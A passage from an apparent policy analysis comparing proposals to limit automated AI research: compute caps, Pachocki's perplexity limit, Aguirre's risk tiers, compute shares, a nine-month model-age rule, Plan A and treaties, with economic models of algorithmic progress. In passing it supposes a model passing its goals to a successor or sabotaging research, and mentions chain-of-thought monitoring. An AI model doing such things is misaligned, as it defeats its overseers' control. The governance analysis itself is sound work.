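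The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers this option in principle, because it rewards a company for whatever makes its work safer. A developer could choose an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. If it caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, it would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a compute limit would only slow the work. The group also prefers the timing. Holding research to a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research.

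Its reservations are about the people who would run such a system. A risk estimate is a judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. A compute limit is harder to abuse because it applies to all companies alike, and an auditor who ignores a breach leaves evidence of it. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and might neglect research that helps only in the long run, because a risk limit applies only to the present. The system would need competent assessors from the start, but METR's existing reports on AI companies do not give numerical estimates of risk.

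### Pachocki's perplexity limit

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". This would replace the assessor's judgement with measurement.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

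- log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
- perplexity = e raised to the log-perplexity

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published log-perplexities, which convert as follows if they use natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
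|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

Pachocki expects the next range to bring further transformative abilities. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027. He compares this to how OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve mathematical problems. A perplexity limit would apply to the resulting models regardless of how much of the research AI had done. This is an advantage over automation thresholds, because inspectors would not have to work out whether people or AI had the ideas.

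Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

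#### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, nor does it reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near that floor a small improvement in perplexity may bring a large gain in ability.

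The third weakness is the most serious for a limit on automated research. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always have the lower score, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent would have the correct first choice every time and a log-perplexity of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99 percent on nine questions and 40 percent on the tenth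 would get one wrong, but its log-perplexity would be 0.10.

David Manheim raised a different objection on the day of the proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total log-loss (the sum of −ln p over all its tokens) of 117. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.65. The second would break a limit of 0.70 by falling below it, though it is no more capable than the first.

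Three OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, since dividing by words instead of tokens gives both models 1.17. Manheim answered that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. The choice of test text may be harder to fix. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, and a test that every company used could end up in training data.

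Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, expects that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it wants. Manheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game. He agrees, though, that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, and he would start with a full stop to training. More fundamentally, Stein-Perlman objects that developers waiting at the limit would keep finding better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, or a rival outside it stole those algorithms, much more capable models could follow quickly. He would rather cap research compute. IFP's design is less exposed to this problem because its thresholds apply to research activities as well as finished models, but it would have to move enough people and chips away from algorithmic research to stop unused improvements from accumulating.

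## The view that the two should be combined

Stein-Perlman's objection to a perplexity limit applies to any limit on finished models, and better algorithms also weaken a compute cap. People who want both limits hope each will work where the other fails.

Evaluators who test the models would notice improvements in algorithms that inspectors who count FLOP would miss. If the evaluators underrate a model, the cap still limits the size of its successor, as it does in MIRI's draft.

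The two limits also differ in timing, since the cap applies before training and the trigger applies from the first test for as long as the company uses the model. The later period matters for automated research because a company can improve a finished model with little extra compute, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might become a capable AI researcher a year later without coming much closer to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and only a new test would reveal the change.

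A regulator that has both limits can also accept a looser cap. MIRI wants a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because its draft relies almost entirely on the cap and the research ban. Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher and relies on safety duties to deal with dangerous models below it. Developers could then train many harmless models that MIRI would prohibit, but the safety of models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP would depend on tests and approvals, which MIRI does not trust. A government could keep the low cap and add triggers, but most people who propose combining the limits want to avoid the drawbacks of a low cap.

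### Aguirre's tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published Aguirre's plan in 2025. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* sort AI systems by three properties:

- **Strong autonomy:** the system can carry out complex tasks with many steps in the real world without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
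- **Strong generality:** the system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, and AlphaFold does not.
- **Strong intelligence:** the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, and GPT-4 does not.

The duties grow with the number of properties. Many of these duties involve a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use.

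| Risk tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Independent safety audits, and an approved safety case that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels |
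| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the national authority's approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

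By these definitions, GPT-4 belongs in RT-1. An automated AI researcher would need all three properties, so its developer would have to get a plan approved before training it. But evaluators cannot confirm that a model has the properties until it exists. A regulator would probably have to look at the developer's previous model and assume that any larger successor belongs in at least the same tier.

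None of the tiers refers to AI research. A general agent that helps experts write code and one that could replace a company's entire research staff might both be in RT-3, with the same duties. A regulator worried about automated research would want another trigger between them.

The appendix describes RT-4 as any model that "also exceeds" one of the two compute limits. This could mean that the ban covers only models already in RT-3, but Aguirre's plan for introducing the cap applies it to all training runs. The inference limit equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, at the speed MIRI assumes for each. A system running at that limit would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

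#### How Aguirre counts compute

Aguirre's method of counting compute may matter more for automated research than his tiers do. A typical per-run cap leaves out the compute used by experiments and by the agents that run them. Aguirre counts every earlier computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied data. If another AI system produced some of the input, the count goes back through that system's computations. The count stops only where a person made a significant change. Trial models that people reject do not count.

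Taken literally, this makes the cap tighter as people do less of the work. Suppose a company uses:

- 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the final training run
- 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for trial models
- 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to run the agents that design and compare them
- 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train those agents

If people choose among the trials and substantially rewrite the agents' design, the total that counts is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well under the cap. If the agents do everything, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the model is illegal. Any successor that this model designed alone would start with the whole 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP counted toward its total. A chain of AI systems building one another would therefore reach the cap quickly, which is what a limit on automated research should achieve. The weakness is the word "significant", because a company could have an employee make token changes, and an auditor would have to decide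 whether they were enough to restart the count.

#### Who can change the cap

The cap would begin in the United States, where the executive branch would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed it while the government negotiated with other countries. The government could lift the pause if those countries refused to take similar steps. Later, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the limits. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that were safe, for instance if developers could prove that their systems were safe. As in MIRI's draft, the agency would need capability tests to know how far to lower a limit.

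Aguirre also uses compute to decide who is liable for harm. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would have to pay for damage even if they had been careful. A developer could escape this strict liability by staying below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, and would only need to supply credible estimates of its compute. To escape it above the threshold, a developer would need an approved safety case showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. This gives companies an easy way to show that they are not a concern, and reserves the expensive assessments for the largest systems.

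### Compute shares that follow capability

Aguirre's cap stays fixed until an agency changes it, while the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for the United States would adjust the cap routinely as capabilities rise.

In one option, frontier companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and research agents. The company in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure would have to cut its research compute by about 92 percent. Its fleet would then have to grow almost thirteenfold to make up the loss. Shortly before, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a milder example in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for all research and development.

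Some safety research also improves capabilities. In its projections, the AI Futures Project counts this as another 5 percent of compute for capabilities research. Publication should discourage companies from exploiting the overlap, because a company that did so would pay for all the compute and share the results with its competitors. The group would still start with a safety minimum of only about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked. A minimum that low would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on their customers' data. Otherwise, an outside firm could do their research for them and count as a customer.

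The government would measure capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and adjust the shares accordingly. It would also consider capability when deciding when to start strict limits. The group is confident that these should begin at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits would clearly be good today, while others think they would be neutral or only slightly good.

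The group acknowledges that waiting for the milestone is risky because AI might pass more dangerous ones before everyone agrees that it has reached this one. This is a reason to have some compute limit, even a loose one, in place before the trigger. The group recommends immediate trials with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

#### Only older models may do research

The AI Futures Project's alternative is to limit which models do the research. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In a more complicated version, they could not use models above a set capability score.

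The nine-month rule needs no capability test, but its effect depends on how fast capabilities rise. If research ability doubled every year, a nine-month-old model would have more than half the newest model's ability. If it doubled every three months, the older model would have an eighth.

This probably explains the main difference in the group's projections. Progress under the age rule is faster than under the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. A fixed share removes the same fraction of compute throughout, whereas a fixed delay holds research back more as progress speeds up. The two measures therefore act at different stages of AI progress as well as on different parts of the research process.

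Like IFP's conditional plan, the age rule may be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. It also gives the public time with each model before companies use it for AI research, and delays the point at which a model could sabotage that research or pass its goals to its successor. But auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, and each exception for testing or safety work would make cheating easier.

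#### Why choose only one?

The AI Futures Project recommends picking only one of these two options. It gives no reason, but one may be that it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so American limits can provide at most a year or so of delay. Either measure alone might use up most of that time. Adopting both would also require auditors to check how companies used their chips and which models their researchers used.

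That would be an argument against too much delay, but a much weaker one under an international agreement, which the group thinks could provide years or even decades of extra time. With that much time, the group's projections support using both measures, since the compute shares do more to slow early progress and the age rule does more to slow late progress.

The group also has no objection in principle to layering measures. It would allow the age rule together with the minimum share for safety research, and its compute shares already depend on measured capability. It also sees its options as a sequence that starts with a temporary pause, moves to the shares or the age rule, and ends with a limit on risk once competent assessors exist.

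### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

#### The pause and its verification

The plan starts with a compute limit. For about six months in 2029, governments prohibit all large-scale AI research and development, which in effect sets the cap on new training at zero. They enforce the pause through compute declarations and physical inspections. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that this does not require them to share access to their clusters or reveal their algorithms. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary by hardlyworking1, says the likely method is to check that data centres run only existing models.

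The two governments must also know where the chips are. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who helped write the scenario but gives only his own opinion, says they would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, either in data centres too large to hide or through sales records. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would cost several billion dollars initially, and later perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

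#### Conditions for resuming

Training resumes after long negotiations, once the countries have agreed on joint rules:

- Companies may train models and run experiments only in special research data centres. Other data centres may only run approved models.
- AI systems that do AI research must also run in the research data centres, under strict controls.
- Companies publish almost all their research, including algorithms and code. They keep the models' weights, the internal values that training produces, secret.
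- The United States and China decide together which capabilities are too dangerous, and raise the permitted level at the same time and rate.

The main limit is now on capability. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause development at AI that matches the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want. If they do not solve alignment, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely.

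Alexander explains that the plan resumes training because arms control treaties tend to break down after a few decades, as the START agreements on nuclear weapons did. He adds that a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of the chips could build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade, and that secret projects would keep getting easier as chips and algorithms improved. This argument is weaker for anyone who expects an agreement to last. The AI Futures Project recognises this, and considers a full shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better.

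#### What Plan A leaves uncapped

Plan A lets the world's total computing power grow after the pause. The two governments restrain algorithmic progress and let most improvement come from larger training runs. Kokotajlo thinks that if the agreement then collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. His team therefore proposes building new data centres where the rival country could seize them, so that the owner would destroy its chips before the rival could take them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia.

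A cap on total compute would be a simpler backstop. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed keeping much of Plan A but heavily restricting the supply of compute, which would slow algorithmic progress. The commenter guessed that in many cases this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years. No published model supports the guess, but the proposal would leave less hardware for a race if the agreement failed.

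Publishing research weakens any compute limit, because a secret project can use the new algorithms too. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred rules, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside secure data centres without outside contact. It still prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and thinks outside experts would catch errors in companies' safety cases.

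Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In one of the reactions collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that even a partial or poorly executed version would help, because verification and transparency provide much of the benefit.

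### Two other treaties

Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* only partly combines compute caps with capability triggers. Its licences also cover changes to existing models, so a company that made a model more capable without using much compute would still need permission. For automated research, though, the plan would from the start prohibit using AI systems to improve other AI systems, rather than waiting for a system to reach a measured level of research ability.

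The conditional AI safety treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty sets no upper limit on compute, so a developer could train a model of any size as long as the auditors were satisfied.

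### The designs compared

| Design | What it caps | What triggers duties | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Training at 10²⁷ FLOP; inference at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence | Registration, safety cases, approval before training | National authorities for the tiers; an international agency for the caps |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Capabilities research at about 5% of a company's compute | Automated Coder, then measured capability | The shares begin, then tighten or loosen | US government, with auditors |
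| AI Futures Project, age rule | No compute; only the age of models used for AI research | A model finished training less than nine months ago | Companies may not use it for AI research | US government, with auditors |
| Plan A | New training at zero during the pause; no total compute cap afterwards | The jointly agreed capability ceiling | Progress stops until both countries raise the ceiling | United States and China |
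| *A Narrow Path* | Training at 10²⁷ FLOP; clusters at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Changes that make an existing model more capable | The developer needs a licence | Licensing authorities |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Nothing; a compute threshold brings audits | Auditors find unacceptable risk | Development pauses | Network of AI safety institutes |

None of these designs combines a fixed limit on a company's total research compute with duties based on measured research ability. The AI Futures Project's compute shares come closest, because they limit all capabilities research and would become strict once AI could replace a company's software engineers. But the limit is a percentage, so the government would have to keep lowering it as companies bought more chips.

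## How much automated research can achieve under a fixed compute cap

Even if a government kept lowering a company's research share, it would limit only physical compute. A compute cap works as a backstop only if AI progress slows once compute stops growing. Automated researchers might prevent that slowdown by finding algorithms that get more capability out of each permitted FLOP. But finding those algorithms also takes compute, and the strength of a cap depends largely on how much it takes.

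### How quickly better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose a cap permits C FLOP per training run and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. Then:

- effective compute after t years = C × gᵗ
- years until the cap permits what once took M times as much compute = ln M ÷ ln g

Estimates of g differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024, from hundreds of older language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. This covers only pretraining. For model development as a whole, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate by Ho of 10 times. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times.

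The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its last column shows when a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP, an amount the MIRI draft would allow without permission.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1 | 4.2 |
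| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues, all development | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 times | Illustration | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Ho, all development | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 times | Illustration | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | Top of Barnett's range | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A tenfold saving is plausible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose training took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

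All these rates are uncertain, partly because outsiders have poor data on the compute behind models released since 2024. Even the older estimate may be too high. Ho and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for bias in the data might cut this about tenfold, which would lower the yearly gain from about 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

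The older estimates also cover years when people did nearly all the research and had more compute each year. Automation could speed up algorithmic progress relative to those years, and a compute cap could slow it.

### Many discoveries took little compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute researchers had used to make past discoveries. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

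He then checked which of these projects would have fitted under a cap. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the GPT-2 limit at around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring training. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed only short tests.

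At the speed MIRI assumes, eight H100s perform 10²¹ FLOP in about 35 hours. The 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored could perform that much computation about 500 times a year. Only the draft's research ban prohibits such work.

Barnett's figures could be off in either direction. Published papers omit failed experiments, and other researchers often use much more compute later to confirm that an idea works at scale. He could not study the leading companies' secret methods, and he left out everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and they might turn to ideas that take less compute to test.

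Innovation is also taking more compute. Among projects that used a meaningful amount, the FLOP per project grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical project in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow algorithmic progress. But he means a cap on the total compute a researcher or company uses over a period, and a per-run cap of the same size would not necessarily stop such a project.

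### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett's count weights a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. To measure how much compute the main innovations saved, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, swapped modern components for older ones, and recorded how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at this scale, far less than the factor of 22,000.

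They attribute most of the gap to model size. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early style of transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Better balancing model size and the amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, reduced it another 3.7-fold. These two changes account for 88 percent of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale, and the other innovations in the reconstruction add a reduction of only about 2.6-fold.

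If this is right, the rates in the table overstate how fast a fixed cap would lose its effect. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from running the same algorithms at ever larger scale, and those gains would end when scale stopped growing. A new algorithm could still bring a large one-off gain under the cap, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers might not recognise it, because an algorithm that excels at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

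The history of the transformer suggests that a compute cap is not a very reliable obstacle to finding better algorithms. Barnett (2025) calculates that the transformer's inventors used 1/25,000 of the compute that the MIRI cap would allow for a single run. A strict cap would not have prevented its invention, although developers needed much larger runs to learn its full value.

The extrapolation is also long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The study leaves out improvements in data and recent reinforcement learning methods.

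A more basic objection, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to keep scaling. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at the permitted size. Historical data cannot show how many such algorithms exist, because no leading developer has had to look for them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite extreme with a simple model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this model, a cap would be very effective while it lasted, but developers could use the improved algorithms as soon as it ended. Stein-Perlman saw the same danger in a perplexity limit.

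### When more AI researchers stop helping

Suppose a company could suddenly run a million automated researchers but had no more compute for experiments. Economists study this with a formula for research output F that combines labour L, whether human or AI, with research compute K. If both have equal weight:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labour can replace compute. Start with K = L = 1, so that F = 1, and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks to nothing and output approaches a ceiling:

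F → 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5, and 16 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

F is the amount of research done at a given moment, so a ceiling on F limits the speed of progress but does not stop it. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and doubling F doubles the pace. With F doubled, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP after about one year instead of 2.1. At 16 times the normal pace, it would take about seven weeks. Real progress would be slower, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. Still, a compute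 bottleneck would have to be fairly severe to keep a cap effective for long.

#### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If companies can easily replace staff with compute, they should have bought much more compute per employee as a result.

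The first version of the model gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The first version counts research compute in FLOP. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of the largest models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. As the largest models grow, each such experiment takes more compute.

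Neither number deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They admit that this effectively fixes the number of large experiments, which the second version is meant to study. The assumption may also be far off. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the two sources define research the same way, OpenAI's research compute that year was about nine times its training compute, not a third of it.

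The second version also implies that the type of cap matters. A per-run cap stops the largest models from growing, so full-size experiments stop needing more compute. The hypothetical developer with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year could run 3,000 experiments a year at the full 10²⁴ FLOP, and more each time it bought chips. Experiments would become scarce only under a cap on total research compute. Even if the pessimistic estimate of σ is right, it supports a budget cap much more than the per-run caps in most treaty proposals.

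### Whether progress would feed on itself

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, who can then improve the algorithms again. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating without more compute or more people. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
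- how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, which nobody has measured well
- how many points the index rises for each unit of growth in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, which implies a gain of about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so by their estimate the loop does not yet sustain itself. They also think the return is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

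The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve, the same disputed rate that determines how fast a cap erodes. If they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the first quantity becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If staff are only twice as productive, as the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers suggests, the return is about 4 percent and the loop falls short of the threshold at either rate of improvement.

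Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two kinds of improvement that the loop needs, each of which must have a rate of return above 1. AI systems must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will hold back progress. They must also do more work per unit of compute, because a fixed number of chips can otherwise run only a fixed number of automated researchers. His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. The plausible range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden had earlier used computer vision to estimate the returns to software research, and their figure is similar to the one for efficiency, at 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

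Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

His condition does not include the amount of compute. In his model, a company with a quarter of the chips would progress more slowly at first, but whether its progress eventually accelerated would depend on the same two returns. A tighter cap on the compute that runs automated researchers would therefore delay any acceleration without removing the danger of it. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it does not show whether capping that compute would stop the acceleration.

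A compute cap may delay progress only modestly. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that leading American companies, with sixteen times the compute of Chinese ones, should have a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of compute adds equally to that lead, cutting a company's compute to a quarter would set it back by about six and a half months.

### What a capability trigger would add

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without some restrictions on research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer graphics chip might be able to train a dangerous model, which would make compute controls useless. He sees no clear point of no return that a government could recognize in time.

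Automated researchers would make that point come sooner, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Barnett therefore wants governments to track how far companies have automated AI research, at least through mandatory reports. He favours a compute cap, but knowing when to impose one still requires measuring capability.

How strict the triggered obligations should be depends on how much compute limits research. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, a cap on total research compute might keep limiting progress for years after AI systems took over the work. The trigger could then impose light duties, such as reports and audits, and regulators would have time to correct the error if they detected the capability late or misjudged it. The trigger would matter more under a per-run cap, since automated researchers could still run thousands of experiments within the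 limit.

If AI labour easily replaces compute, a cap on training compute might, within months of full automation, no longer slow the development of new models much. The obligations would therefore have to be triggered before that point, and they would have to restrict the use of existing models for research, not just require reporting.

A government can measure efficiency progress instead of deciding in advance which of these is true. Tadepalli finds that the rate of this progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all his other inputs together. Regulators could track how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and tighten the cap whenever that figure falls faster than they had assumed. If they expected a threefold gain each year, they would lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ after two years. If the true gain was tenfold,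 the cap would need to be 10²², and without the measurement they would permit runs eleven times too large.

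## Whether research capability can be measured well enough to trigger obligations

Efficiency figures show a regulator that algorithms are improving, but not whether people or AI systems are finding the improvements. A capability trigger needs a measure of how much research AI can do. There are four main candidates:

| Measure | What it captures | Who can measure it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
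| Benchmark score | Success on a fixed set of research tasks | Anyone with access to the model | Soon after training |
| Time horizon | The length of task that a model completes half the time | An evaluator with suitable tasks and data on how long people need for them | Soon after training, unless the model outgrows the tasks |
| Share of research led by AI | How people and AI divide the work | The developer, or an auditor who can read its records | Within weeks of the work |
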